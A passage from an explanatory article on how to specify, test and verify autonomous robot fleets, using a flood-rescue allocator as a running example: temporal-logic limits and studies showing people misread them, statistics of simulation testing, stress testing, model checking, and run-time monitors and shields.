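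The commander prepares the directive with lawyers, engineers, operational experts and specialists in simulation and decision-making. They run the system through simulated missions at a speed people can follow. For example, they slow down a defence that reacts in milliseconds so they can examine each decision, and speed up an undersea patrol that lasts for weeks so they can stay attentive. The team uses these runs to decide what the system may do and which events trigger each action.

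Devitt lists what the document should contain:

- the system's capabilities and weaknesses
- the terrain, weather and other conditions it is approved for
- the types of mission it may carry out
- the legal rules that apply
- the commander's goals and attitude to risk
- who is responsible for which functions
- safety procedures, and how to recover a damaged machine
- the records it must keep for later review.

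During the mission, the system compares what it senses with the scenarios in the directive and acts within the limits written there. When the link returns, it sends the commander a record. For the evacuation, a directive could have specified whether delays add up, how long to keep trying the radio, and how large a detour a casualty's condition justifies.

Devitt wants directives to cover inaction as well. She asks whether an uncrewed vessel on a secret mission should reveal itself to help a stranded boat. A milder case in the flood would be the drone passing a family on a roof while flying to the levee. Somebody should decide beforehand whether it stops.

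She acknowledges the weakness of her model. There is plenty of evidence that advance care directives fail to improve the outcomes that matter, because a patient's condition changes quickly and few conversations are detailed enough to cover what actually happens. She answers that machines are easier to limit than people, and that an autonomous system can't change its mind or depart from what the directive allows.

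A directive helps only with the cases somebody foresaw. If nobody thought of a fallen tree, a vehicle that obeys its directive perfectly leaves a wounded soldier stranded behind the tree. A directive therefore also needs a default for everything it leaves out, and "stop and wait" is a much better default for inspecting a levee than for evacuating a casualty. The directive also works only if the software stays within its limits, which the vehicle in the evacuation did not do. One way to enforce those limits is a run-time monitor, a separate program that checks each proposed action.

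### Writing a limit in temporal logic

A program can check a limit only if the limit has a single meaning, and limits written in English are often ambiguous. Some engineers therefore write limits in temporal logic, a notation for statements about what must happen over time. Linear temporal logic (LTL) describes a sequence of steps. Signal temporal logic (STL) adds clock times and measured quantities such as speed or battery charge.

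Suppose the rescue service wants the drone home before its battery runs out. In STL, with times in minutes, an engineer might write

**G**₍₀,₂₄₀₎ ( battery < 20% → **F**₍₀,₁₀₎ at depot ).

**G** means "always", **F** means "at some point", and the arrow means "if … then". The small numbers are time windows. The formula therefore requires the drone to be at the depot within ten minutes whenever its battery is below 20% during a four-hour mission.

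*Feedback Makes Perfect* (2026), a paper on translating English into STL, explains that STL can also measure by how much a flight meets or misses a requirement. If the rule is that the battery must stay above 20%, a flight whose lowest reading is 26% passes by 6 percentage points, and one that drops to 17% fails by 3.

The depot formula allows behavior that the rescue service surely doesn't want. The drone may land with 15% charge, take off again without recharging, return nine minutes later, and repeat this until the battery dies. This satisfies the formula because the drone is always less than ten minutes from being at the depot.

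Leaving out the **G** is worse. The rule then applies only at the start, when the battery is full, so every flight passes.

### Whether people can tell what a specification means

Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022) began the research for *Little Tricky Logic* after two of them attended a talk on robot planning in which the speaker made a mistake while introducing LTL. Neither the speaker nor the audience noticed. The team then tested students taking a university logic course and researchers who had used LTL before. Participants translated short formulas into English and English sentences into formulas, mostly about a panel of coloured lights or a robotic locomotive.

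| Group | Wrong when reading a formula | Wrong when writing one |
|---|---|---|
| Students, class of 57 | 23% | 47% |
| 29 researchers | 15% | 28% |
| 11 students, thinking aloud | 24% | 47% |

Writing, the task that sets a machine's limits, was much harder than reading. The most common error was leaving out "always", which is also the error that makes the battery rule useless.

A commander is more likely to approve a specification than to write one. *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic* (Siu, Leahy and Mann, 2023) tested people on a task similar to approving one. The 62 participants came from the general public and from research groups that work on formal methods, the mathematical techniques for specifying and checking systems. Each participant saw 30 starting positions in a simple game of capture the flag, along with an STL specification for the blue team's moves in each. They had to decide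 whether every plan that met the specification would win, some could lose, or no plan could meet it.

Average accuracy was 45%, with a standard deviation of 20 points. Half the specifications were valid, so someone answering "valid" every time would have scored about 50%.

Participants tended to judge specifications valid, so they were usually right about the valid ones and usually wrong about those that allowed blue to lose. Wrongly accepting a specification is the dangerous mistake, because it means approving a limit that permits the accident it should prevent. Siu and colleagues suspect that some people stopped looking once they had found one winning plan. The researchers found signs of a similar bias when they reanalysed Greenman's data.

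Making the formulas easier to read didn't help. Participants saw some specifications as formulas, some as indented English text and some as decision trees. They tended to prefer the text but were no more accurate with it. Those who knew formal methods scored somewhat higher (the correlation was only 0.28), but they were just as confident when wrong as when right. Only 13 participants knew formal methods, so that comparison is fairly weak.

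It is hard to say how far this carries over to a real mission. The task was new to everyone, and a commander who had worked with one system for years might do better. But a real mission could also be harder, since the opponents in the test never moved and, as Siu and colleagues point out, the specifications were simple compared with what most mobile robots need. Of 25 earlier papers that claimed people could interpret such specifications, none had tested the claim on anyone except their own authors.

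Siu later worked with Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024) to try to improve people's judgement through active learning, in which participants work through the material themselves instead of only reading it. The paper's full title, *STL: Still Tricky Logic (for System Validation, Even When Showing Your Work)*, suggests that this did not solve the problem.

### Judging examples instead of formulas

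Language models can now draft the formulas, but someone still has to check them. *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (2026) describes two aids for people who don't know the notation. The model explains which part of the requirement each part of the formula represents, and another program can draw the formula as a timeline. The timeline is probably the safer check because it is drawn directly from the formula. If the model mistranslates the requirement, its explanation may still describe the requirement rather than the formula it wrote.

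Siu and colleagues recommend showing people examples of behaviour alongside the specification. STL Debugger already does this for engineers, who write a formula, inspect behaviour that fits it, and revise the formula if the behaviour is not what they meant. *Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios* (2024) describes using the tool to write rules for dangerous driving situations and reports that it helped even people trained in logic, though this is based on the authors' own experience rather than a controlled test.

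In *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries*, Roy and Huang (2026) use software that infers the formula from the user's answers, so the user never sees it. In their example, a robot collects and delivers objects, and the user wants every pickup followed by a delivery, with no second pickup in between. The software keeps a large set of formulas that fit the user's answers so far. It picks two, builds a short run that one allows and the other forbids, and asks the user whether the run is acceptable. When the user rejects "pick up, pick up, deliver", the software discards every formula that allows it. In this example, it reached the right formula after 16 answers and one hint in plain English, or after 20 answers without the hint.

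When the software compared all the remaining candidate formulas, it identified all 36 target specifications. It started with ten labelled runs for each and asked fewer than seven questions on average. But a program that already knew the target answered the questions. A tired commander may answer wrongly, and because each answer removes every formula that contradicts it, a single mistake can remove the right one.

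The method relies on judgments that people can plausibly make. If the software prompted the head of the flood rescue to decide whether the drone may land with 15% charge, take off again and return nine minutes later, she would say no, and her answer would eliminate the faulty battery rule.

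## Testing in simulation and what the numbers prove

Once the rescue service has settled its limits, it can run the allocator through simulated floods and count how often it goes wrong. Simulation is cheap and puts nobody at risk. The commander usually gets a figure such as "299 missions, no failures". That figure can be strong evidence or almost none, depending on which missions the testers ran and what they counted as a failure.

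### Running a simulation campaign

Testers first define the conditions of use. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) asks for formal requirements that list the decisions the system must make, the knowledge they require, the operating conditions, and the "fitness criteria" for judging whether a decision was effective. For the flood, the conditions include the river level, the daylight, the number of working robots and the state of the radio link. Ten conditions with ten settings each give ten billion combinations. The department estimates billions to trillions for an autonomous system.

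Testers need evidence that a machine can handle even conditions that look harmless, where they would take a person's ability for granted. *Operational Testing of Systems with Autonomy* (Wojton, Porter and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a recruit. Nobody tests whether a recruit can walk on sand as well as on asphalt, because anyone who has reached 18 has a general way of walking. An allocator that handles three robots well, by contrast, may have learned a method that works only for three.

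Next, the testers sample missions with conditions drawn at the rates they expect in real floods, to estimate how often the allocator will fail in service. They may also vary the conditions far more widely than real floods do, which engineers call domain randomization, to see how the policy performs in unexpected conditions. Failures in these missions reveal weaknesses, but their frequency doesn't show how often the allocator would fail in real floods.

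The testers then run the policy, preferably with the exact software that will go into the field. They can't script a whole mission in advance because they don't know what the allocator will do. For example, a script that blocks the road when the boat reaches the school is useless if the allocator sends the drone there instead. In *Scenario-based System Testing for Distributed Robotics Applications*, Peleska, Brüning and colleagues (2026) present a test language for teams of robots that is designed for this problem. Their tool chooses and runs test steps during the mission. They illustrate it with robots on a salvage mission.

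After scoring the outcomes and the decisions, the testers search for failures. The developers retrain the policy on those failures, and the testers run it again on missions that the developers have neither seen nor used in training.

The Department of Defense recommends alternating between a simple simulator and a realistic one. Testers run large batches in the simple simulator to find the conditions where the policy nearly always succeeds or nearly always fails. They then use the slower, realistic simulator for the conditions in between, where they have most to learn. If the realistic runs contradict the batches, the simple simulator usually has a flaw, so the testers repair it and run the batches again. This is a sensible way to spend money, but it fills the realistic runs with hard cases, so 8 failures in 40 of those runs should not be reported as a 20% failure rate.

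### How a completed mission can hide a bad assignment

The greedy plan for the flood takes 30 minutes to reach all three sites, and the best plan takes 18. If the pass mark is 30 minutes, both plans succeed, and the greedy allocator would have a perfect record after a thousand missions like this one. But it would fail on a day when the current added five minutes to the boat's trip to the levee.

Sparrow, Tate and colleagues wrote *Assessing the Quality of Decision-making by Autonomous Systems* (2018) at the Institute for Defense Analyses, a nonprofit that runs research centres for the US government. They argue that mission results alone can't verify a machine's decisions, because testers will only ever see a tiny share of the possible situations and so need to know why the system did well in those they saw. That requires records of what happened inside the system, as well as of its inputs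 and outputs.

Sparrow and colleagues divide a decision into perception, reasoning and selection. They call a choice bad if it goes against the mission's goals and priorities even though the system had a complete and correct picture of the world. Their example is a test car that killed a pedestrian in 2018. Early reports suggested that the car had detected her but had not tried to avoid her. It might have mistaken her for something harmless, such as a plastic bag, or predicted that she would be out of the way in time. Or its designers might have left swerving to the human driver because the car raised too many false alarms. Sparrow and colleagues offered these only as possibilities because the investigation was still going on. Each explanation would call for a different repair, and the collision alone doesn't show which one is right.

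Testers can separate some of these causes in an allocator by scoring every assignment twice. They compare it with the best assignment on the data the allocator had, then with the best assignment in the simulated world as it really was. The shortfall is called regret. Two cases from the flood, in minutes of total travel, show the difference:

| Case | Regret on the allocator's data | Regret in the true world | Where to look |
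|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy plan, travel times correct | 16 | 16 | The choice |
| Best plan on paper, but debris slows the boat | 0 | 5 | The data |

Retraining might cure the greedy habit. It would do little for the boat, because the allocator chose correctly from a table that was wrong.

A system's picture of the world can also be correct but incomplete. Sparrow and colleagues give the example of a car that might brake better on ice if it also recorded the temperature. An allocator with accurate distances but no information about the current has much the same problem, and another sensor or data feed would probably fix it.

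Reducing other weaknesses makes something else worse. Raising a radar's threshold for movement cuts false alarms but also misses more slow targets. Likewise, an allocator that reacts to every small change in the forecast wastes time turning robots around, while one that hardly ever reacts leaves a boat heading for a job that no longer exists. Sparrow and colleagues want testers to find out which kind of weakness they have before anybody tries to fix it.

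#### Tests that don't need the right answer

With a hundred boats, nobody can calculate the best plan, so testers can't calculate the regret exactly. *Before Autonomy Takes Control* (2026), a survey of software testing in robotics, describes ways to test a system when the best plan is unknown. One is property-based testing, in which testers state a rule that must hold in every run, such as "no robot goes near the weir", and let a program generate missions that might break it. Researchers have tested an agricultural robot this way in randomly generated virtual crop fields.

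In metamorphic testing, testers compare two runs. They change the input in a way that has a known effect on the right answer, even though they don't know what that answer is. Suppose the drone's trip to the school takes 13 minutes instead of 10. A slower drone can't reduce the best plan's total time. But the greedy method now sends the boat to the school, and its total falls from 58 minutes to 42. The testers have found a fault, because the method's original plan can't have been the best one.

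### What a clean record proves

Let *p* be the share of missions in which the allocator fails. If the missions are independent, the chance that it gets through *n* of them without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for *p* gives

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*),

which is the 95% upper bound on the failure rate after *n* clean missions.

| Missions with no failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
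|---|---|
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

Dividing 3 by the number of missions gives almost the same answer. The 95% describes the test, in the sense that an allocator with a true failure rate of 1% or more would have at most a 5% chance of getting through 299 missions without a failure. The 95% is not the probability that this allocator is good enough.

Showing that the failure rate is below one in a million takes about three million missions without a failure. Sparrow and colleagues point out that the US military fields systems containing explosives only after analysis has put the chance of a catastrophic failure at about that level, because no test programme could demonstrate it. A simulator could run three million floods, but the bound would then apply only to simulated floods, and any difference between those and real floods would matter far more than the remaining statistical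 doubt.

If the allocator fails once, the testers need 473 missions to support the same 1% bound, because they have to solve

(1 − *p*)ⁿ + *np*(1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻¹ = 0.05.

Testers should decide before they start whether to allow a failure. If they plan for 299 missions with no failures but extend the test to 473 whenever they see one, an allocator that fails in 1% of missions has a 7.6% chance of passing instead of 5%. Allowing one failure from the outset also makes good allocators more likely to pass. One that fails once in a thousand missions would pass the 299-mission test 74% of the time and the 473-mission test 92% of the time.

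The commander also needs to know whether an error rate is per assignment or per mission, and how serious the errors are. A long mission may involve 500 assignments. With an error rate of 0.1% per assignment, and if errors are independent, the chance of at least one error is 1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰, or 39%. Many of those errors may waste only a minute or two, so testers should grade them by severity. The Department of Defense suggests tracking major failures, minor failures, losses of control and incorrect decisions over time, and using the trends to predict when a system will be good enough. It also warns that most models for such predictions don't account for changes in the environment.

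### When the trials are not independent

Suppose the testers ran 300 missions without a failure, but on only ten maps. If the map largely determines whether the allocator fails, they have closer to ten independent trials than 300. Ten trials without a failure support an upper bound of only 26% on the failure rate.

Assignments within a mission depend on each other even more, because a robot sent to the wrong place starts its next job from there. An allocator that averages half an error per mission might make at least one error in 39% of missions, or it might make fifty errors in one mission out of a hundred and none in the rest. These two cases need very different precautions, so testers should count failed missions as well as failed assignments.

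Sparrow and colleagues warn that machines with the same design and training are likely to fail in identical ways, possibly all at once. If ten boats run copies of one policy and that policy misjudges a flooded underpass, sending a second boat after the first gives little protection.

The overall failure rate also depends on the mix of missions. Suppose an allocator fails in 0.2% of missions with a working radio and in 8% without one. If the radio is out in one test mission in ten, the overall failure rate is just under 1%. In floods where the radio is out in half of missions, the rate is about 4%.

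Sparrow and colleagues argue that statistical sampling won't work for autonomous systems, because nobody is likely to know how often each situation will come up. They also doubt that designed experiments, in which testers systematically choose combinations of conditions, can guarantee adequate coverage. The Department of Defense recommends designed experiments and notes that its regulations require scientific test and analysis techniques.

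Both sides accept that exhaustive testing is impossible, so they disagree less than they seem to. A bound is still valid for the mix of missions that produced it. Testers can make it more useful by reporting important conditions separately, for example 299 missions without a failure while the radio was out. A commander facing a flood with no phone mast then has a bound that applies to her situation.

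#### Retraining

When developers retrain a policy to fix a failure, its weights change, so the earlier trials no longer support the bound for the new version. A change that stops the boat getting stuck behind the school may also alter its choices at the levee. The old results are still a reason to expect the new version to behave similarly.

Running the new version on the old missions doesn't restore the statistical guarantee, because the developers have seen those missions and may have trained on them. Results on new missions can also mislead if the developers get enough attempts. Suppose they submit twenty versions, each with a true failure rate of 1%, and each version is tested on 299 new missions. The chance that at least one version completes all its missions without a failure is about 64%. A commander who hears only about that version would overestimate its reliability, so the testers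 need to report how many versions they tried.

When a system keeps learning after delivery, the Department of Defense treats its test results as a snapshot of how it behaved when tested. In the department's example, a vehicle gets stuck on fallen branches and learns to avoid brown surfaces, so it might then avoid passable brown ground.

### Searching for failures on purpose

Running random missions is an inefficient way to find rare failures. In adaptive stress testing, a second program learns by trial and error which disturbances make the system fail. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, 2018) describes a search that needs no access to the system's inner workings. One version needs only to control the random numbers that drive the simulator.

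*Efficient Autonomy Validation in Simulation with Adaptive Stress Testing* (2019) states the problem as

maximise *P*(*s*₀, *a*₀, …, *s*ₜ, *a*ₜ) subject to *s*ₜ ∈ *E*.

Each *s* is a state of the simulated world, each *a* is an action the search takes to disturb it, and *E* is the set of states that count as failure. In the flood, *E* might contain every state in which people are still waiting at the school after an hour. The search looks for the most likely chain of events that ends in *E*, so if two ordinary problems are enough to make the allocator fail, it won't report a failure that takes six unlikely ones.

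Searches of this kind have found weaknesses in very capable policies. In *Multi-Agent Diagnostics for Robustness via Illuminated Diversity*, Samvelyan, Paglieri and colleagues (2024) tested TiZero, a policy that plays simulated eleven-a-side football. As in a team of rescue robots, each player's best move depends on what its teammates do. TiZero had trained for 45 days on a large computing system and was the leading policy for the game. The search used regret to measure how badly TiZero handled each situation, and collected a varied set of situations in which it made tactical mistakes. The variety is useful to developers, who might otherwise get many versions of the same flaw. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025), a thesis that covers the same work, notes that such policies also overfit to the opponents they trained against.

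A low score doesn't show whether the robots failed as a team. *Testing for Coordination Failures in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines a coordination failure as one that arises from incompatible choices, even though each agent takes the action it rates highest. Similarly, the greedy flood plan combines three sensible choices into a poor plan. The paper's method, DisQ, searches for missions with low total reward. The paper mainly claims that DisQ finds lower rewards and more missions below a set threshold, and it separately measures how well these results match visible breakdowns in coordination.

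Searching for failures in a detailed simulator is slow. *Finding Failures in High-Fidelity Simulation using Adaptive Stress Testing* (Koren, Nassar and Kochenderfer, 2021) presents a method that first looks for failures in a less detailed simulator, then adapts them to the detailed one. In the paper's case studies, this took significantly fewer steps in the detailed simulator than searching there from the start.

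#### Why the search gives no failure rate

Suppose that in each flood there is a 20% chance that the boat is slow, a 10% chance that the radio drops out, and a 5% chance that the road is blocked, and that these events are independent. The allocator fails whenever at least two of them happen.

| What goes wrong | Probability |
|---|---|
| Slow boat and no radio | 1.9% |
| Slow boat and blocked road | 0.9% |
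| No radio and blocked road | 0.4% |
| All three | 0.1% |
| **Any failure** | **3.3%** |

A perfect search returns the likeliest failure, the slow boat with no radio, which has a probability of 1.9%. The failure rate is the sum of the probabilities in all four rows. A realistic simulator would have far too many rows to add up, each with a tiny probability.

The share of searched missions that fail is also a poor estimate of the allocator's failure rate. If 600 of 1,000 missions fail, that 60% mostly reflects how good the search is at finding failures. If the search finds none, the allocator may be sound or the search may be weak. Testers therefore need two sets of missions, one from the search to guide repairs and one drawn at random to estimate the failure rate.

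Searching for failures is also useful after retraining. Lee describes a differential version that looks for failures that occur in one system but not in another. Developers can use it to compare the new policy with the old and check whether retraining has made anything worse.

### From the simulator to the field

The reality gap is the difference between simulated and real performance. The Department of Defense attributes it to uncertainties, interactions and collaborative behaviour that simulators leave out. Simulator speed can also contribute. A simulator that runs a hundred times faster than real time may give an allocator a hundredth of its usual time to compute, and if the allocator can't keep up, the results may be less useful.

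The department advises testers to check a simulator against physical tests and to compare the spread of results as well as the average. Suppose the boat takes 12 minutes on average both in the simulator and on the river. In the simulator, nearly every trip takes between 11 and 13 minutes, but on the river some take 25. A tester who compared only the averages would not notice that the simulator leaves out the long trips, which are the ones that endanger people.

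*Verification of Autonomous Systems* combined simulation with real flights to test an algorithm that kept three uncrewed aircraft in a swarm. Two days of flying produced 13 sets of data. On average, the distances between aircraft differed from the ideal by 5.61 metres, and the aircraft broke their separation limits less than 6.39% of the time. The best results were a deviation of 0.27 metres and violations 0.43% of the time. The aircraft lost 4.94% of the data packets they sent each other.

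These figures compare the flights with an ideal, so they don't measure how wrong the simulator was, and the algorithm controlled spacing rather than assigning tasks. But even with only three aircraft and the same algorithm, the average deviation was about twenty times the smallest, so a single good flight would have been a poor guide to the rest. Thirteen flights are also a very small sample. Even if none had a violation, they would have supported an upper bound of only 21% on the share of flights with one.

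*Aerial Robots Persistent Monitoring and Target Detection* (2025) reports other field experiments, with 5 and 11 drones, whose results matched the theory's predictions. In one, three of the five drones failed in succession and the algorithm kept working. The researchers assumed, though, that neighbouring drones would detect each failure promptly. Testers whose radios lose one message in twenty should check that assumption before they rely on the result.

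### What official guidance asks for

The Department of Defense's September 2025 guidebook treats simulation as a complement to live testing and warns against relying on it too much. It recommends that the government own the simulators it uses, so that a developer isn't evaluating its own work. It also recommends that test teams join when the requirements are written, combine evidence from many methods into one argument for the system, and keep checking after delivery that the model still fits the conditions.

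The guidebook is advisory. It covers military systems that act physically and excludes "human decision aids that do not physically act". An allocator that sends orders straight to boats is presumably covered, as part of the fleet. The same software might not be covered if it only recommended assignments to an operator, even if the operator accepted every one. The guidebook doesn't cover a civilian rescue service, but the service could still use its methods.

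The Department of Defense published a companion volume, the *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook*, in February 2025. *Early and Developmental Test and Evaluation of AI-Enabled Systems* (Jordan and Sparrow, 2025) lists data, synthetic data and the visibility of the model among its topics.

According to Inside Unmanned Systems' *Trends*, the department's new frameworks require firms to prove that their systems will work "without question, in every scenario". No test could prove that, and the September guidebook does not claim that its methods are enough to guarantee success.

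The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) sets firmer rules for operational testing, in which testers judge whether a system works for its users in realistic conditions. Developers may use three sets of data, one each to train, tune and test the model. Government testers keep a fourth set that shares no data with the other three, and they don't show it to the developers. The fourth set should represent real operations and include unfamiliar situations and faulty inputs.

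The manual also requires test plans to specify when, how and how often the developers train and retrain the model, including any training during the tests, and which tests each new version then needs. Training twice on the same data can produce two different models, and testers must allow for this. After delivery, they must support monitoring of the system, including returning to an earlier version if the current one causes problems.

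Following these rules would address many of the objections to a figure like "299 missions, no failures". But as issued, the manual focuses on supervised learning, in which a model learns from examples with known answers, and it "does not apply to reinforcement learning, generative AI, and other advanced types of AI". The department promised to update it when test procedures for those had matured. The manual would probably cover the network that Bichler and colleagues trained to copy exact solutions, but it would not cover the boat policy that Lin and colleagues trained by trial and error, or a language model that turns the commander's words into orders.

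## Mathematical proof and checks during the mission

A proof covers every case its assumptions allow, while even a million simulated floods leave some untried. Engineers can rarely prove much about a large learned policy directly, so they usually prove something about a simplified model of it, or about a small program that checks the policy's orders during the mission.

### Model checking

A model checker is a program that explores every situation a modelled system can get into. Engineers describe the system as a set of states and transitions. In the flood, a state might record where each robot is, which tasks are done and whether the radio works. A transition is a step from one state to the next, such as the boat reaching the school or the radio dropping out. They also supply a property to check, such as "the boat never leaves the school before the search is finished", usually written in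 temporal logic.

The model checker starts from the initial state and follows every possible transition until it finds no new states. If no state or path breaks the property, the property holds for the whole model. Otherwise the checker returns a counterexample, the sequence of steps that led to the violation. For example, the radio drops out, the road closes, and the allocator sends the boat to the clinic with the school half searched. An engineer can replay that sequence and repair the fault. *Formal Specification and Verification of Autonomous Robotic Systems*, a 2018 survey, notes that "we checked every state" is fairly easy to explain to people with no training in formal methods, which would include most commanders.

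As a fleet grows, it soon has too many possible states to check. Suppose each of the three robots is at the depot or one of the three sites, each task is done or not, and the radio works or doesn't. That makes 4³ × 2³ × 2 = 1,024 states. Ten robots and ten sites make 11¹⁰ × 2¹⁰ × 2, or about 53 trillion. Recording each robot's battery charge in ten steps multiplies that by another ten billion. A checker can skip states the robots could never reach, but the number left still tends to grow exponentially with the size of the fleet.

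In *Modelling and Model-Checking a ROS2 Multi-Robot System using Timed Rebeca*, Trinh, Sirjani and colleagues (2025) checked a model of five robots whose routes crossed on a 50-by-50 grid. In one set-up, the checker explored 19,264 states in 496 milliseconds and found no collisions or deadlocks. Ten robots on a larger grid produced 434,615 states. With more robots or longer routes, the checker ran out of memory on a 16 GB laptop.

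In another set-up, all five robots had the same speed and waiting time, so they tended to arrive at crossings together. The checker found a collision after 6,816 states. Three of five ordinary simulation runs with the same settings finished without a collision, so a tester who saw only those runs would have missed the fault.

These results depend on the model matching the robots. The robots scan their surroundings every 0.1 seconds, and the model requires them to take more than two scan intervals, or 0.2 seconds, to cross each 0.255-metre grid cell, so they must stay below 1.275 metres per second. Trinh and colleagues wrote the model and the robot software by hand and compared them only on selected cases, so the proof could fail to hold for the robots if they missed a difference. The check covered how the robots moved but not the choice of which robot went where, because their destinations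 were already set.

The problem is harder when it includes assigning tasks to robots. *Simultaneous Task Allocation and Planning Under Uncertainty*, published in 2018, compared its method with a full joint model of the team, but could only do so for up to two robots because the joint model was so large. Its method produced plans for teams of four and eight robots, but the computing time grew exponentially with the number of tasks.

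Some fleets can be verified without modelling every robot. *Automatic Verification of Parameterised Interleaved Multi-Agent Systems* (2013) reports that a standard checker could not build a model of 90 robots within an hour, while a different method checked two robots in under 0.1 seconds and proved the property for any number of them. This method suits fleets of interchangeable robots, but not fleets that mix boats, drones and ground vehicles.

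When a model is too large to search fully, engineers can sample paths through it instead. *AS2FM* (2025) applies this technique, called statistical model checking, to robot software. Sampling scales better than a full search, but it provides statistical evidence rather than a proof.

### Probabilities and a simplified copy

Probabilistic model checking attaches a probability to each transition and calculates how likely the system is to satisfy a property. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the clinic road floods and, if it floods, a 30% chance that no other robot can take over in time. The probability that the medicine is late is then 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.03, or 3%. The checker does this kind of calculation over every path in the model.

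In *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation*, Farooq and Iqbal (2026) applied this to teams of simulated drones that had learned to find targets while sending each other messages. They recorded 100,000 of the network's decisions and trained a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no tests, to copy them. They then translated the tree into a model for PRISM, a probabilistic model checker.

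| Drones | States | Total time | Peak memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 142,000 | 18 minutes | 0.8 GB |
| 5 | 1.28 million | 52 minutes | 3.2 GB |
| 7 | 9.87 million | 3 hours 46 minutes | 12.4 GB |

For five drones, the calculated chance of a collision during a mission was 0.3%, below the 1% limit. The drone team met 16 of 18 requirements, including all five safety requirements. One of the two it failed required it to capture all three targets within 200 steps at least half the time.

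But the calculation describes the tree, which chose the same action as the network in only 97.9% of cases. Farooq and Iqbal prove a worst-case bound on the difference. If the two disagree with probability ε at each step of a mission lasting *H* steps, then

network's collision risk ≤ tree's collision risk + *H* × ε.

With 200 steps and a disagreement of 2.1%, the bound is 0.003 + 200 × 0.021, or about 4.2. Since no probability can exceed 1, the bound is useless here, as Farooq and Iqbal acknowledge. They therefore ran the original network through 10,000 simulated missions and measured a collision rate of 0.2%. That is good evidence, but it means a simulation test connects the proof to the policy that would actually fly.

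Farooq and Iqbal also don't prove that a team of seven drones stays below the 1% limit. Their checker examines two drones at a time, imitates the others from recorded behaviour, and adds up the collision risks of all the pairs. If the risk for each pair is right, the sum can't be lower than the team's true risk. Seven drones make 21 pairs, and Farooq and Iqbal allow an error of 0.08 percentage points for each, or 1.68 points in total. They write that this still leaves the team well below the limit, but the allowed error alone exceeds it. The rate they measured for seven drones was 0.38%, so the team may well be safe.

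The result also assumes that the drones start at random places on the grid. Farooq and Iqbal warn that it doesn't cover drones that start close together, as a rescue fleet leaving its depot would. Engineers could rerun the check with those starting positions.

### Verifying the network itself

Neural-network verification analyzes the network itself rather than a simplified copy. Engineers specify a range of inputs and try to prove that the output has some property for every input in that range. For the flood, they might want to prove that the allocator ranks the boat above the drone for the school whenever the current delays both by up to ten minutes.

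Suppose the network scores the boat at 40 − *t* and the drone at 35 − *t*, where *t* is the delay and ranges from 0 to 10. The boat always scores 5 points higher. A fast method that calculates the range of each score separately gets 30 to 40 for the boat and 25 to 35 for the drone. Because these ranges overlap, the method can't prove that the boat always scores higher.

Splitting the delay into three shorter ranges solves this example. If a network has fifty inputs, though, splitting each into three makes 3⁵⁰ combinations, or about 7 × 10²³. Exact methods avoid listing them all, but Farooq and Iqbal note that the general problem is NP-hard, which means nobody knows a method that stays fast on every large network.

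Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification*, report that many current verification tools accept only small or medium-sized networks with a simple structure, while the most capable robot policies use more complicated ones. They also find far less work on policies for several robots than for one. The boat policy that Lin and colleagues trained, in which each boat compares itself with its teammates, is probably beyond most of these tools. A proof about one choice also wouldn't show what happens after a hundred in a row.

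### Checking each assignment as it comes

Engineers can instead leave the policy unproved and put a run-time monitor between it and the robots:

1. The policy proposes an assignment.
2. The monitor predicts the result from the current travel times, battery levels and other data.
3. If the result breaks no limit, the monitor passes the orders to the robots.
4. If it breaks a limit, the monitor rejects the assignment and looks for a permitted one, for example by asking the policy for its next choice.
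5. If it finds none in time, the robots carry out a fallback that the commander approved in advance, and the operator gets an alert.

Suppose that in the flood, the medicine must reach the clinic within 20 minutes, and mud now adds 3 minutes to every trip the ground vehicle makes. The policy still proposes the old assignment.

| School | Clinic | Levee | Total minutes | Medicine arrives | Permitted? |
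|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boat | Ground vehicle | Drone | 12 + 21 + 12 = 45 | 21 | No |
| Boat | Drone | Ground vehicle | 12 + 15 + 23 = **50** | 15 | Yes |
| Drone | Boat | Ground vehicle | 10 + 20 + 23 = 53 | 20 | Yes |
| Ground vehicle | Boat | Drone | 28 + 20 + 12 = 60 | 20 | Yes |
| Drone | Ground vehicle | Boat | 10 + 21 + 30 = 61 | 21 | No |
| Ground vehicle | Drone | Boat | 28 + 15 + 30 = 73 | 15 | Yes |

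The old assignment still has the shortest total time, but it gets the medicine to the clinic a minute late, so the monitor rejects it. The best permitted assignment swaps the drone and the ground vehicle. It takes 5 minutes more in total, and the levee inspection starts 11 minutes later. The commander has to decide whether avoiding a one-minute delay at the clinic justifies this when she sets the limit, since the monitor only enforces it.

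#### Looking further ahead

A check that looks only at the next result can come too late. Suppose the drone has 20 minutes of charge and the levee is 12 minutes away. It would arrive with 8 minutes left, which breaks no limit, but it couldn't get back.

A shield is a monitor that rules out such dead ends. Engineers calculate its permitted states before the mission. They start with *W*₀, the set of all states that break no limit, and repeatedly shrink it:

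*W*ₖ₊₁ = the states in *W*ₖ from which at least one action leads only to states in *W*ₖ.

When the set stops shrinking, every state left in it has a safe next step that leads to another state in the set. The shield permits only actions that keep the drone in this set. Here it would reject the trip to the levee because the drone would arrive with no safe way to continue.

In *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2021), ElSayed-Aly, Bharadwaj and colleagues point out that a shield needs a much simpler model of the world than a planner does. They suggest that low-resolution satellite images might be enough to build such a model for a disaster search.

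Their shield replaces an unsafe set of actions with a safe one that changes as few robots' actions as possible. This could give a poor result in the flood. Both the 50-minute plan and the 60-minute plan change the orders of two robots, while the 53-minute plan changes all three. A shield that only counted changes might therefore choose the 60-minute plan over the 53-minute one. It would also have to compare travel times to find the best plan.

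#### What shielding costs

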